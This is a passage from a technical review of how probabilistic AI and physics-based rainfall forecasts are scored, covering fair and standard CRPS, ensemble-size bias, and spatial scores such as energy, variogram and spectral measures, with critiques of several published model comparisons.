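The potential CRPS is somewhat too low because the distributions are fitted and scored on the same cases. In the four-day example, two forecasts become perfect only because no other day contradicts them. Even forecasts unrelated to the weather would appear to have about 4% skill with 100 independent cases, or 0.9% with 700.

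Fitting on other years avoids this. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) holds out two years at a time when scoring African rainfall forecasts. However, the converted forecasts can contain only amounts that already occurred in the fitting data. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may therefore assign zero probability to a new record, so that every model gets the same score for record rainfall, however informative its original forecasts were.

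Conversion also corrects bias and supplies a suitable spread, so it is a form of postprocessing, and comparing a converted forecast with only a raw ensemble is unfair. A normal ensemble with half the correct spread scores 0.610 even with unlimited members, which is worse than the 0.564 of a converted single forecast with the same information. *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation…* (2024) handles this well by comparing a converted rainfall network with both raw and postprocessed ECMWF ensembles.

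A converted single forecast generally lacks information about how uncertainty changes from day to day. Suppose the standard deviation of the outcome is 0.5 on half the days and 1.5 on the others, and the single forecast is the same on both kinds of day. Converting it to a distribution by adding its past errors gives an expected CRPS of 0.597. An unlimited ensemble with the correct spread each day scores 0.564, which is 6% lower because of the additional information. Comparing the ensemble's CRPS with the MAE of the unconverted forecast gives a much larger difference of 29%.

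Gneiting and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in ECMWF forecasts of pressure, temperature and wind. The single high-resolution forecast's potential CRPS was close to the ensemble's mean CRPS. It was slightly better one day ahead, where fitting on the test data probably helped, and worse at seven and ten days, when an ensemble adds more.

Nath and colleagues treat deterministic and generative models alike by converting the single forecasts and the ensemble means in the same way. They found that this was more effective than using the full ensembles and took less computation. However, it discards any information in the ensemble that is not in its mean, so a tie shows that the single forecast is as informative as the ensemble mean, but the full ensemble may still be better.

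*A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) builds an ensemble without using past errors, by combining a deterministic model's forecasts for the same moment from successive start times. This lagged ensemble method treats every model the same way, but the ensemble members have different lead times. Gneiting and colleagues object that including shorter lead times makes the score too optimistic an estimate of what a real ensemble would achieve.

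### Comparing single values or equal numbers of members

Another approach is to reduce the ensemble to one value. *IRENE* (2026), which describes an ensemble model for radar rainfall over Italy, reports the MAE of the ensemble mean alongside the CRPS. That MAE measures the quality of the central forecast but not the spread. For rainfall, however, MAE should be used to score the median, and squared error to score the mean. In the rainfall example, the mean of thirteen members has an MAE of 0.182 mm, while their median has an MAE of 0.100 mm. Scoring the mean by MAE would therefore make a perfect ensemble look almost twice as bad as a dry forecast.

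The mean of a small ensemble is also an imperfect estimate of the forecast distribution's centre. In the normal example, the mean of thirteen members has an MAE of 0.828, about 4% above that of the best single value. A small difference in favour of the deterministic model may therefore be due only to the number of members.

Matching ensemble sizes by picking one random member is worse, because it compares a best guess with a random draw. In the normal example, this makes the single forecast look 29% better. This method would be suitable for comparing one physics-based run with one member of a generative ensemble, if both are meant to be realistic examples of possible weather.

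A subset of several members must also be drawn at random. In *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling*, the physics-based fine-scale model starts from three of fifty ECMWF members, chosen as the driest, the middle and the wettest over Switzerland. These members are more spread out than random draws would be, so the fair CRPS subtracts too large a spread term. If the outcomes and all fifty members follow a standard normal distribution, the lowest, middle and highest members have an expected fair CRPS of about 0.28, half the correct value of 0.564. The effect should be smaller in a single grid cell, because the members were chosen by rainfall over the whole area, but it still favours the three-member ensemble.

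To compare a deterministic model with thirteen generative members as users would receive them, the analyst can convert the single forecast into a probability distribution and draw thirteen random values from it. Both standard CRPS values then include the same kind of sampling penalty. Repeating the draws and averaging the scores reduces the noise that random sampling adds to the deterministic model's score.

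## What have published rainfall comparisons shown?

In most comparisons from 2025 and 2026, generative models have a lower CRPS than physics-based ensembles or deterministic networks. When both systems are ensembles of similar size, changing the CRPS formula usually doesn't change the ranking, although it may shrink the generative model's advantage. When a generative ensemble is compared with a single forecast, the ranking can depend on the formula and on the choice of test cases.

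The best-known earlier models used fairly large ensembles. DGMR, introduced by Ravuri and colleagues in 2021 for short-range radar forecasts, had twenty members. LDCast, a 2023 diffusion model by Leinonen and colleagues, had thirty-two, and a 2023 analysis of a conditional generative adversarial network used fifty to match the ECMWF ensemble. For reliable ensembles of these sizes, the standard CRPS is only 5%, 3% and 2% too high, respectively. DGMR has since become a benchmark for newer models, some of which train directly on a form of the CRPS. Ensemble sizes now range from three to ninety, so correcting for ensemble size matters more than it did.

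Six recent studies vary in design. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (Fahad and Singh, 2026) corrects and enlarges a small physics-based ensemble. *CSU-PCAST* (Xiong and Chen, 2025) forecasts global rainfall with a neural network. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues, 2026) and *IRENE* are both about nowcasting, which extends sequences of radar images into the next hour or two. The other two are about downscaling, which adds fine detail to coarse rainfall maps.

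| Study | Observations | Forecast | Members compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahad and Singh | Global rainfall analysis, 2021–2025 | Weekly means, 1 to 4 weeks ahead | 4 or 90 against 4 |
| Xiong and Chen | Global satellite estimates, January and July 2023 | Six-hour totals, up to 15 days ahead | 30 against 30 |
| Nagashima and colleagues | Four radar data sets | Up to 100 minutes ahead on the main data set | 16 against 1; 8 against 8 |
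| *IRENE* | Italian radar | Up to 2 hours ahead | 10 from the new model |
| Lemaire and colleagues | Radar-based data for the United States, Europe and East Asia, 2022 | Hourly maps refined from 24 to 2 km, with no lead time | 8 against 1 |
| *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling* | Swiss radar and gauges, two storms | Six-hour means, 1 to 3 weeks ahead | 50, 3 and 1 |

### Better forecasts or more members?

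Fahad and Singh started from FIMr1p1, an American physics-based model with four members per start date. Their own model uses flow matching, a method that trains a neural network to turn random noise step by step into a realistic field. Summary statistics of the four physics-based members guide the process, and the model generates ninety new members. Fahad and Singh compared the two systems with the standard CRPS, first using random groups of four generated members and then all ninety:

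| Generated members | CRPS, physics-based model (mm/day) | CRPS, generated ensemble (mm/day) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.591 | about 1.24 | 22.0% |
| 90 | 1.591 | 1.079 | 32.2% |

The generated ensemble's CRPS falls by about 13% between the two rows. For a reliable ensemble, it would fall by 19%, from 1.25 to 1.011 times the unlimited-ensemble score. The smaller fall suggests that the generated ensemble has too little spread. The size-conversion formula gives an average distance of about 1.36 mm/day between generated members and a fair CRPS of 1.07 mm/day. Members of a reliable ensemble with that fair CRPS would be 2.14 mm/day apart on average. The paper's direct measurement also shows too little spread, at only 0.80 times the error of the ensemble mean.

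The 32.2% figure is accurate for the two products as users would receive them, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the learned correction. If the physics-based model were reliable, running it ninety times instead of four would by itself lower its CRPS by 19%.

The 22.0% is a better measure of the correction, but equal numbers of members do not remove the bias completely. The bias depends on spread, as Fahad and Singh themselves point out. They define the fair CRPS but keep the standard version in their tables. The fair result depends on how far apart the four physics-based members are:

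| Average distance between physics-based members | Their fair CRPS (mm/day) | Reduction by the generated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 33% |
| 1.36 mm/day, as in the generated ensemble | 1.42 | 25% |
| 2.55 mm/day, as in a reliable ensemble | 1.27 | 16% |

The gain would disappear only if the physics-based members were more than 4 mm/day apart, nearly twice the distance in a reliable ensemble with the same fair CRPS. The ranking is therefore safe, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to more than 25%.

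Ensemble size matters more for one of the paper's smaller claims. To see which parts of the model helped, Fahad and Singh trained simpler versions and compared ninety members of each with the same four physics-based members. The simplest version, which started from unstructured noise and did not adjust its spread, reduced the CRPS by 14.1%. They take this as confirmation that the basic method provides much of the skill. But increasing a reliable physics-based ensemble from four members to ninety would reduce the CRPS by 19%, so the comparison does not show that the simplest version improved the forecast distribution.

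Comparisons among the versions are more reliable because each version has ninety members. Adding noise with realistic large-scale patterns increased the reduction from 14.1% to 24.1%, and adjusting the spread as well increased it to 28.4%.

That last figure is the average of five separately trained copies of the full model, with a 95% interval of about ±2.0 percentage points. The 32.2% comes from a single copy. Resampling the forecast dates gives a misleadingly narrow interval because it leaves out the random variation between training runs. For the first week of the four-member comparison, it gives a 90% interval of only 29.2 to 29.9%.

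### Comparisons with equal ensemble sizes

If two ensembles both have M members, switching from the standard to the fair CRPS can change their ranking only if their spreads differ. In the extreme case of one reliable ensemble and one with no spread, the ratio of their scores changes by a factor of 1 + 1/M, which is a change of 12.5% with eight members and 3.3% with thirty.

Xiong and Chen compared their model, CSU-PCAST, with the American Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS). CSU-PCAST had a lower CRPS at every lead time up to 15 days. Each ensemble had thirty members, so the choice of CRPS formula is unlikely to matter much. Both systems start from American operational analyses, so CSU-PCAST does not benefit from reanalysis data that would be unavailable in daily forecasting.

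A bigger concern is that Xiong and Chen trained their model on IMERG, NASA's satellite-based rainfall estimates, and also evaluated the forecasts against it. The model could therefore learn systematic errors in IMERG, while GEFS could not. They also interpolated GEFS from a 0.5° grid to their model's 0.25° grid.

An example map in the paper shows GEFS producing widespread drizzle over the oceans where IMERG has none. Such drizzle raises the average CRPS, and simple postprocessing might remove it. The Brier scores fit this explanation, because CSU-PCAST scores better than GEFS at 0.1, 1 and 5 mm throughout the forecast but slightly worse at 10 and 20 mm after about 8 to 10 days. Better forecasts of light rain can therefore improve the average CRPS even when forecasts of heavy rain are worse.

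The test covers only January and July 2023. Because 15-day forecasts overlap heavily within a month, these two months contain few independent weather situations. The results support the claim that CSU-PCAST predicted IMERG rainfall better than uncorrected GEFS forecasts in those months, but they do not show how it would compare with a postprocessed GEFS.

The nowcasting model of Nagashima and colleagues, PG-FMM, also has an equal-sized comparison. Its competitor is FlowCast, another flow-matching model. Generating sixteen FlowCast members for the whole test would have taken about 72 hours, so they used eight members from each model and the first 512 of 8,096 test sequences. PG-FMM had a CRPS of 0.031 and FlowCast 0.038, a difference of 18%. (The scores are not in millimetres, because the data are radar estimates of the liquid water in a column of air, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.)

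Nagashima and colleagues do not give their CRPS formula, but PG-FMM scores better than FlowCast whether the scores are standard or fair. If they are standard and FlowCast is reliable, its fair CRPS would be 0.038/1.125 = 0.034, still higher than PG-FMM's 0.031, which the correction could only lower. It is less certain whether FlowCast performed at its best, because the released version had a different resolution and forecast length, so Nagashima and colleagues had to reproduce and adapt it.

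Smaller differences in CRPS are less reliable, even when the ensembles are the same size. PG-FMM takes a separate forecast of how the rain will move as input, and Nagashima and colleagues tested four versions of this input with sixteen members each. They also calculated the critical success index (CSI), the number of correctly forecast events divided by all events that were forecast or observed. A higher CSI is better.

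| Motion forecast given to the model | Mean CSI | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3525 | 0.0312 |
| Classical extrapolation | 0.3373 | 0.0308 |
| AlphaPre, a deterministic network | 0.3571 | 0.0299 |
| Learned motion, growth and decay | 0.3601 | 0.0298 |

One published comparison concludes that a poor motion forecast is worse than none. Its CSI results support this, but its CRPS results do not, because classical extrapolation has a slightly better CRPS than no motion forecast. With sixteen members, differences in spread could move a CRPS comparison by up to about 6%, so the formula alone might reverse a difference of 1%. The results also come from a single training run of each version.

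For Italy, *IRENE* reports a lower CRPS for its model than for two probabilistic competitors, DGMR and STEPS, at every lead time up to two hours. STEPS is an established method that moves the observed rain along its recent path and adds random perturbations. Including it makes this a more demanding test than a comparison with a single forecast. The comparison with DGMR is less informative about model design, because the study uses an existing trained version of DGMR, whereas IRENE was trained on the Italian radar archive.

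IRENE was also trained on the almost fair CRPS, so its good CRPS partly reflects its training objective. The training and evaluation scores still differ somewhat, because training used a logarithmic scale and the evaluation is in mm/h. On the MAE of the ensemble mean, IRENE leads only for the first 90 minutes, after which DGMR's heavily smoothed fields and, to a lesser extent, STEPS become competitive. This is consistent with the CRPS result because the MAE of the mean ignores spread. Together, the two results suggest that IRENE's advantage late in the forecast lies more in its representation of uncertainty than in its central forecast.

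### Ensembles against a single forecast

PG-FMM's main results compare it with single forecasts, mostly using the CSI. Nagashima and colleagues combine sixteen members into one map, taking the pattern from their mean and the rainfall intensities from the individual members. On the American data, this map has a mean CSI of 0.361, compared with 0.326 for AlphaPre. A single PG-FMM member scores 0.339, so about 40% of the gain over AlphaPre remains without an ensemble. Nagashima and colleagues do not compare their CRPS with the MAE of a deterministic forecast because they consider the two not comparable.

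Lemaire and colleagues compare the fair CRPS of eight members generated by a diffusion model with the MAE of a deterministic U-Net, a type of neural network common in image processing. They used two test sets, one weighted towards rainy maps and one drawn at random. On the rainy set, the diffusion model's average CRPS is 0.529 mm, 19% lower than the U-Net's MAE of 0.650 mm. If the diffusion ensemble is reliable, its standard CRPS would be about 0.595 mm, still 8% below the U-Net's MAE. The ranking also holds in each region.

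It is much less secure on the random maps, which are mostly dry:

| Region | U-Net, MAE (mm) | Diffusion, fair CRPS (mm) | Diffusion, standard CRPS if reliable (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.069 |
| Europe | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| East Asia | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.095 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The diffusion model's average advantage of 12% almost disappears with the standard CRPS, and the ranking reverses in East Asia. The true standard scores are probably slightly higher than those in the table, because the diffusion ensemble has too much spread on the random maps. For a user who receives eight members, the diffusion ensemble may therefore score no better than the U-Net's single map.

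The U-Net's result is hardly better than a forecast of no rain. That forecast has an MAE equal to the average rainfall, which in the randomly sampled training data is 0.07 mm for the United States and Europe and 0.09 mm for East Asia. The comparison is approximate because the test year may have been wetter or drier.

The U-Net's training helps explain its dry forecasts. Lemaire and colleagues took the fourth root of rainfall before minimising the squared error, so the network was trained to predict the mean of the fourth root rather than the mean rainfall. If there is a 10% chance of 1 mm and otherwise no rain, the mean fourth root is 0.1, which converts back to 0.0001 mm. The network therefore forecasts almost no rain where rain is unlikely, much as the median would.

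The choice of test set can also reverse a ranking. SerpentFlow, a generative model that trains without matching pairs of coarse and fine maps, scores 0.575 mm on the rainy maps, better than the U-Net's 0.650 mm. On the random maps, it scores 0.088 mm, worse than the U-Net's 0.079 mm, even though the fair CRPS is the more favourable formula for the ensemble. Both test sets are valid, but only the random one represents ordinary weather.

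Ensemble size has little effect when Lemaire and colleagues compare two versions of the same model. Generative models trained only on American data had a CRPS 5.0% higher in Europe, on average, than the same models trained on European data. In East Asia, the increase was 1.4%. Both versions have eight members and use the same formula, so most of the sampling effect cancels. The U-Net had larger increases, 9.4% in Europe and 3.5% in East Asia.

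Rampal and colleagues' 2026 intercomparison of downscaling methods also covers a U-Net, a generative adversarial network and diffusion models. In such studies, CRPS differences between the two generative methods are easier to interpret than differences between either one and the U-Net, because the generative methods can produce ensembles of equal size.

### Three expensive members against fifty

*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling* uses the fair CRPS to compare three members from the physics-based model WRF with fifty from the other systems. It has only three WRF members because physics-based downscaling is too slow for large ensembles. One WRF member took about 24 hours to run on several processors, whereas the diffusion model produced fifty members for each of three lead times in 10 to 20 minutes on a graphics processor, after about 10 hours of training.

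The test consists of two severe storms in Switzerland, each over 48 hours. The table gives skill scores relative to average summer rainfall for forecasts one, two and three weeks ahead.

| System | Members | June 2018 storm | June 2021 storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 50 | 0.21, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.13, 0.17 |
| Diffusion, one sample per ECMWF member | 50 | 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.13, 0.17 |
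| Diffusion, fifty samples from the control run | 50 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.00, −0.16, −0.03 |
| WRF | 3 | 0.27, 0.14, 0.32 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 |

The first two rows are nearly identical. Diffusion downscaling did not noticeably improve the CRPS of the ECMWF ensemble, although it improved other measures such as the distribution of rainfall amounts. Both ensembles have fifty members, so the standard CRPS would lead to the same conclusion.

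The third row shows that ensembles of fifty members can differ in how well they represent uncertainty. Samples generated from a single ECMWF run share that run's errors, and their spread was at most 0.22 times the error of their mean. The diffusion model added fine detail to the run but represented little of the uncertainty about the larger weather pattern.

WRF appears to be the best system for the 2018 storm at one and three weeks, but this result depends heavily on using the fair CRPS instead of the standard one. WRF's spread nearly matched its error in both cases (ratios of 0.98 and 1.04). If its three members behaved like a reliable ensemble, their standard CRPS would be about a third higher than their fair CRPS. WRF's skill would then fall from 0.27 to about 0.03 at one week and from 0.32 to about 0.09 at three weeks. The ECMWF scores would change by no more than about 0.02, so the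 ECMWF ensemble would rank higher.

The fair CRPS could still be the right choice for judging how well a larger WRF ensemble would perform, but using the driest, middle and wettest ECMWF members as inputs favours WRF. Comparing WRF with three ECMWF members chosen in the same way would have shown how much of WRF's lead comes from this selection.

Chance may be just as important, because WRF does better at three weeks than at one for both storms, although forecasts normally become less accurate with time. The study also chose both storms because they were extreme, so the forecaster's dilemma applies and the scores cannot establish which method is generally better. The reference, a single average amount for each grid cell, is easy for an ensemble to beat.

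### Would a corrected physics-based ensemble do as well?

Many generative models learn to remove systematic errors from a physics-based forecast, but much simpler methods can do that too. In Fahad and Singh's global test, the absolute bias in rainfall fell from 0.44 to 0.19 mm/day. Some of the 22% reduction in CRPS must come from this correction, so the comparison with the raw physics-based model overstates the benefit of a generative method.

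They tested one simpler alternative, quantile mapping, which adjusts each forecast amount so that the distribution of past forecasts matches that of past observations. On extreme rainfall cases three and four weeks ahead, it lowered the CRPS of the four physics-based members by about 7%. Using four generated members instead lowered it by 13% in the third week and 19% in the fourth. With the same number of members, the generative model therefore seems to add something beyond a simple correction.

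But these cases were again chosen for their extreme rain. Across all forecasts, Fahad and Singh found that the predicted probabilities of locally extreme rainfall were hardly better than climatology after the first week. They did not test quantile mapping on all dates, and they say that comparison, or one with another standard postprocessing method, is still needed.

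## Does a low CRPS mean that the rain fields are realistic?

A low CRPS does not mean that the rain fields are realistic. Analysts normally compute the CRPS separately in each grid cell and then average it over the map, so the score depends only on the forecast distribution in each cell, not on which cells are wet together in the same member. An ensemble can therefore have an excellent CRPS even if none of its members looks like a real map of rain.

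### Shuffling the members

An ensemble can have a low CRPS even if its rain fields are unrealistic. If we randomly shuffle the rainfall amounts in each cell among the thirteen members of a good ensemble, independently of every other cell, the storms break up into speckle. But each cell still has the same thirteen amounts, so its CRPS is unchanged, and so is the average over the map. This is true of both the standard and the fair CRPS, whatever the observations are. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which describes a machine-learning weather model, uses this argument to justify adding a second term to its cell-wise training score.

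Shuffling harms forecasts of the total rain over an area. Suppose a front is equally likely to bring 10 mm to all ten cells of a river catchment or to miss it completely. A correct ensemble gives a 50% chance that the catchment average is 10 mm. If the ensemble is large, shuffling makes the cells independent, and only about 5% of the members have an average of 8 mm or more. The cell-wise CRPS is 2.5 mm both before and after shuffling.

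Sorting the members, instead of shuffling them, can make the total look too uncertain. Ruparell and colleagues demonstrate this in the ECMWF memorandum on hydrology with an artificial ten-day forecast of river flow. Its eleven members have flood peaks of similar size, but on different days. They build a second ensemble by joining the lowest values of every day, then the second lowest, and so on. Forecasters often plot such quantile curves, and readers easily mistake them for possible sequences of flow.

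Both ensembles have the same CRPS on each day, between 15 and 45 m³/s. For the total of the ten daily flows, the CRPS is 127 m³/s for the true members and 438 m³/s for the quantile curves. The lowest quantile curve has low flow every day and the highest has high flow every day, so the totals vary far too much between curves.

### A storm in the wrong place

Now suppose that 10 mm falls in one of ten cells and the other nine stay dry.

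| Forecast | Mean CRPS over the ten cells (mm) |
|---|---|
| One forecast, storm in the wrong cell | 2.0 |
| One forecast, 1 mm in every cell | 1.8 |
| No rain anywhere | 1.0 |
| Thirteen members, storm equally likely in each cell | 0.97 (expected) |
| Unlimited members, storm equally likely in each cell | 0.9 |

The forecast with the misplaced storm is wrong by 10 mm in two cells, while the dry forecast is wrong by that much in only one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Even when a storm is certain to occur somewhere, a single forecast of a storm beats the dry forecast on average only if its storm has more than a 50% chance of being in the right cell.

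Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) point out in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* that the double penalty encourages models trained on squared error to smooth out unpredictable features. In the example, the mean squared error is 20 for the misplaced storm, 10 for no rain and 9 for 1 mm everywhere, so the uniform drizzle scores best even though it never occurs.

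An ensemble reduces the penalty by placing the storm in different cells in different members. With unlimited members, every cell has a 10% forecast chance of 10 mm. Each dry cell then scores 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 mm, the wet cell scores 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 mm, and the average over the ten cells is 0.9 mm. The advantage over the dry forecast is small and disappears with nine or fewer members.

The unlimited ensemble would also score 0.9 mm after shuffling, although 35% of its members would then have no storm and 26% would have two or more.

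### Averages, maxima and neighbourhoods

A simple remedy is to calculate one number for the whole area from each member, such as the average or the maximum, and then compute the CRPS of that number. Ruparell and colleagues recommend this for any property that matters to the user. The corrections for small ensembles still apply, because the score is an ordinary CRPS. In the storm example, pooling all ten cells gives:

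| Forecast | CRPS of the area average (mm) | CRPS of the area maximum (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm in the wrong cell | 0 | 0 |
| 1 mm in every cell | 0 | 9 |
| No rain anywhere | 1 | 10 |
| Unlimited members, intact | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited members, shuffled | 0.20 | 1.22 |

Both scores detect the shuffling, but the area average cannot distinguish a storm from drizzle, and neither score depends on which cell the storm is in. The analyst therefore has to use pooled scores together with the cell-wise CRPS, and has to choose the size of the areas.

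In *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar*, Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) found a real case that resembles shuffling. One of the models they tested, Axial Attention, predicts a separate distribution for each location, so its samples contain fine-scale noise. On the original 1 km grid, its CRPS was similar to those of their generative model and PySTEPS, a version of the established STEPS method. For averages and maxima over areas 4 km wide or more, it had the worst CRPS of the models.

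Pooled scores did not fully explain forecasters' preferences. PySTEPS scored about as well as the generative model on area averages and somewhat worse on maxima. But when 56 Met Office forecasters ranked anonymous forecasts of heavy rain from the three models, they put the generative model first 89% of the time.

The areas can also overlap. A neighbourhood score centres a window on each cell and compares the forecast and observed averages within it. If the ten cells form a ring and each window covers three cells, a storm forecast one cell away from the real one scores 0.67 mm, two cells away 1.33 mm, and farther away 2 mm. A forecast of no rain still scores 1 mm, so a storm forecast one cell away now beats it. The drawback is that the score penalises errors smaller than the window less, which may matter if a watershed runs between two cells.

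Lemaire and colleagues average their 2 km rainfall maps over fixed blocks of 8, 16 and 24 km and score them again. They also report the fractions skill score, which compares the forecast and observed shares of cells above a rainfall threshold within each neighbourhood. Leinonen and colleagues average over 8 and 64 km, and find that their model's advantage over its competitors grows with the size of the area.

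A forecast can have good pooled scores and still contain visible faults. *WeatherNext 3* reports no systematic loss of rainfall skill relative to the ECMWF ensemble as the pooling areas get larger, for either averages or maxima. But individual members contain faint hexagonal patterns that follow the model's internal mesh and are most severe in the rainfall and weather-station outputs. The patterns are less visible in the ensemble median, so a user who needs only the chance of rain at one place may not notice them.

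### The energy score and the variogram score

Other scores compare whole maps. The energy score is the kernel form of the CRPS with distances between maps in place of distances between amounts:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert .$$

Here **x**ᵢ is the map forecast by member i, **y** is the observed map, and the distance between two maps is the root-mean-square difference over their cells. For a single cell, the energy score equals the CRPS. Replacing M² with M(M − 1) gives a fair version.

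The variogram score compares differences between cells. For a pair of cells a and b, it takes the observed difference in rainfall and the average difference within the members:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\left(|y_a-y_b|^p-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_{i,a}-x_{i,b}|^p\right)^2 .$$

The analyst chooses the weights w and the power p, which is usually 0.5 or 1. Adding 5 mm to every cell of every member leaves the score unchanged, so the score cannot be used alone.

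The next table gives these scores for the storm and the front, for ensembles with unlimited members. The variogram score uses p = 1 and averages over all pairs of cells.

| Score | Storm, intact | Storm, shuffled | Front, intact | Front, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-wise CRPS (mm) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Energy score (mm) | 2.01 | 2.14 | 2.50 | 3.49 |
| Variogram score (mm²) | 16.00 | 16.04 | 0 | 25.00 |

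Both scores easily detect the broken front, but the variogram score barely detects the broken storm, because shuffling only reduces the average difference between two cells from 2 to 1.8 mm.

Small ensembles make weak signals like this harder to detect. For a reliable ensemble with M independent members, the expected value of the standard version of either score is 1 + 1/M times its value for an unlimited ensemble, as for the CRPS. In the storm example, an intact ensemble of 13 members has an expected energy score of 2.17 mm, slightly worse than the 2.14 mm of an unlimited shuffled ensemble. For the variogram score, the penalty from having so few members is about thirty times the effect of shuffling. Fair versions of the scores remove this bias, but Ruparell and colleagues warn that the energy score needs much more data than the CRPS and can be noisier.

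On large maps, the energy score becomes rather insensitive to the relationships between cells, and the variogram score has about 50 million pairs to compare on a map with 10,000 cells. In their 2026 comparison of training scores, Lang and colleagues therefore test local versions that use only each cell's 16 nearest neighbours. A local energy score may not be strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only in how distant places are related can receive the same score. Adding a small multiple of the energy score for the whole map restores strict propriety.

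### Power spectra

A power spectrum shows how much of the variation in a map occurs at each wavelength, from broad weather systems down to single showers. Blurred rain fields have too little power at short wavelengths, and speckled fields have too much. Analysts calculate the spectrum of individual members because averaging the members first would blur even a perfect ensemble.

Ravuri and colleagues used spectra to measure blurring in the forecasts of a deterministic U-Net with a 1 km grid. Its forecasts for 90 minutes ahead had only as much fine detail as radar data averaged over 32 km.

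But a spectrum contains no information about position. Moving the storm to another cell of the ring does not change it, and a radar map from a different day could match the observed spectrum well. Spectra can therefore reveal unrealistic texture, but not whether a forecast is accurate.

### Training on several scales

Training a model on a score directly affects its rain fields, because the model can improve its score at the expense of any property the score does not measure. *WeatherNext 3* attributes its hexagonal patterns to training on the cell-wise CRPS, which allows the model to "cheat" on the relationships between places.

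Its members are still largely realistic, so cell-wise training does not necessarily produce speckle. The network's design also matters. Lang and colleagues explain that the method behind WeatherNext uses the same random numbers at every location to encourage coherent fields. For temperatures at weather stations, however, *WeatherNext 3* has the opposite fault to shuffling. A member tends to be warmer or colder than the ensemble mean over the whole globe, and this offset changes abruptly every six hours.

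In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) first used artificial waves to demonstrate the weakness of cell-wise scoring. The observation and eight members were sine waves of equal height with random positions. The cell-wise fair CRPS was the same whatever the members' wavelength, so it could not identify the right one. Splitting the waves into three ranges of scale and scoring each separately identified the right wavelength.

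They then trained two versions of ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS model on a grid of about 0.25°. The reference version used the cell-wise almost fair CRPS throughout. After the first stage of training, the other version switched to a score with two equally weighted parts, one for a smoothed map and one for the remaining fine detail.

The cell-wise version had too much fine-scale variability, visible as wobbly contour lines on pressure charts. The two-scale version was closer to the reanalysis, though some mismatch remained at the smallest scales. The two versions had nearly the same fair CRPS in daily forecasts for 2019, and the two-scale version took only slightly more computation. However, the published spectra cover only temperature and the height of a pressure surface, which are smoother than rain.

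Nordhagen and colleagues provide evidence for rainfall from a model with 2.5 km resolution over the Nordic countries. They compared versions of the model trained in three ways, and judged how realistic the rain fields were by comparing them with those from MEPS, the region's physics-based ensemble.

| Training score | Rainfall maps |
|---|---|
| Squared error | Too smooth; separate showers blur into widespread light rain |
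| Cell-wise CRPS | Localised showers, but with substantial fine-scale noise |
| Cell-wise CRPS plus spectral CRPS | Sharp and more coherent, with some noise left |

The spectral term splits each map into waves and applies the almost fair CRPS to the size and position of each wave. The spectra agree with the maps. For rainfall, the cell-wise version had far too much power at the shortest wavelengths, while the version with the spectral term came closest to MEPS, with slightly too little power. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the cell-wise version skipped the final training stage, which used longer forecasts.

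Giving the spectral term too much weight can reduce accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the fair CRPS worse, most clearly for temperature. Nordhagen and colleagues warn that a model with a heavily weighted spectral term may preserve realistic structure simply by repeating the initial weather. They chose 0.1, but they do not report how accurate the model would be without the spectral term. At the chosen weight, the model's fair CRPS for rainfall at Norwegian stations was on average 0.6% lower than that of MEPS, so more realistic fields did not prevent a competitive score.

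Nowcasting models use similar terms. A separate version of *IRENE*, trained as a generative adversarial network, penalizes errors in the power spectrum of rainfall. *Pointwise is Pointless?* (2026) combines an ensemble score with a spectral term. It also includes a control run with the same random noise and number of members but a deterministic training score, so developers can tell whether an improvement comes from the ensemble score or from adding noise.

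In 2026, Lang and colleagues compared a wider range of training scores on a coarser grid of about 1°. The cell-wise CRPS and an energy score for the whole map both left the fine scales poorly constrained. In the tropics, the whole-map energy score gave somewhat worse forecasts than the CRPS, and a local energy score with a small global term performed best. The three scores gave similar skill outside the tropics.

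Scoring several scales separately, or adding a spectral term, made the fine structure much more realistic. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of method. These tests used small, briefly trained models. The published spectra cover wind, temperature and pressure-surface height at about 5 km altitude, not rain. Lang and colleagues caution that results may differ at higher resolution, where coherent fields are harder to maintain.
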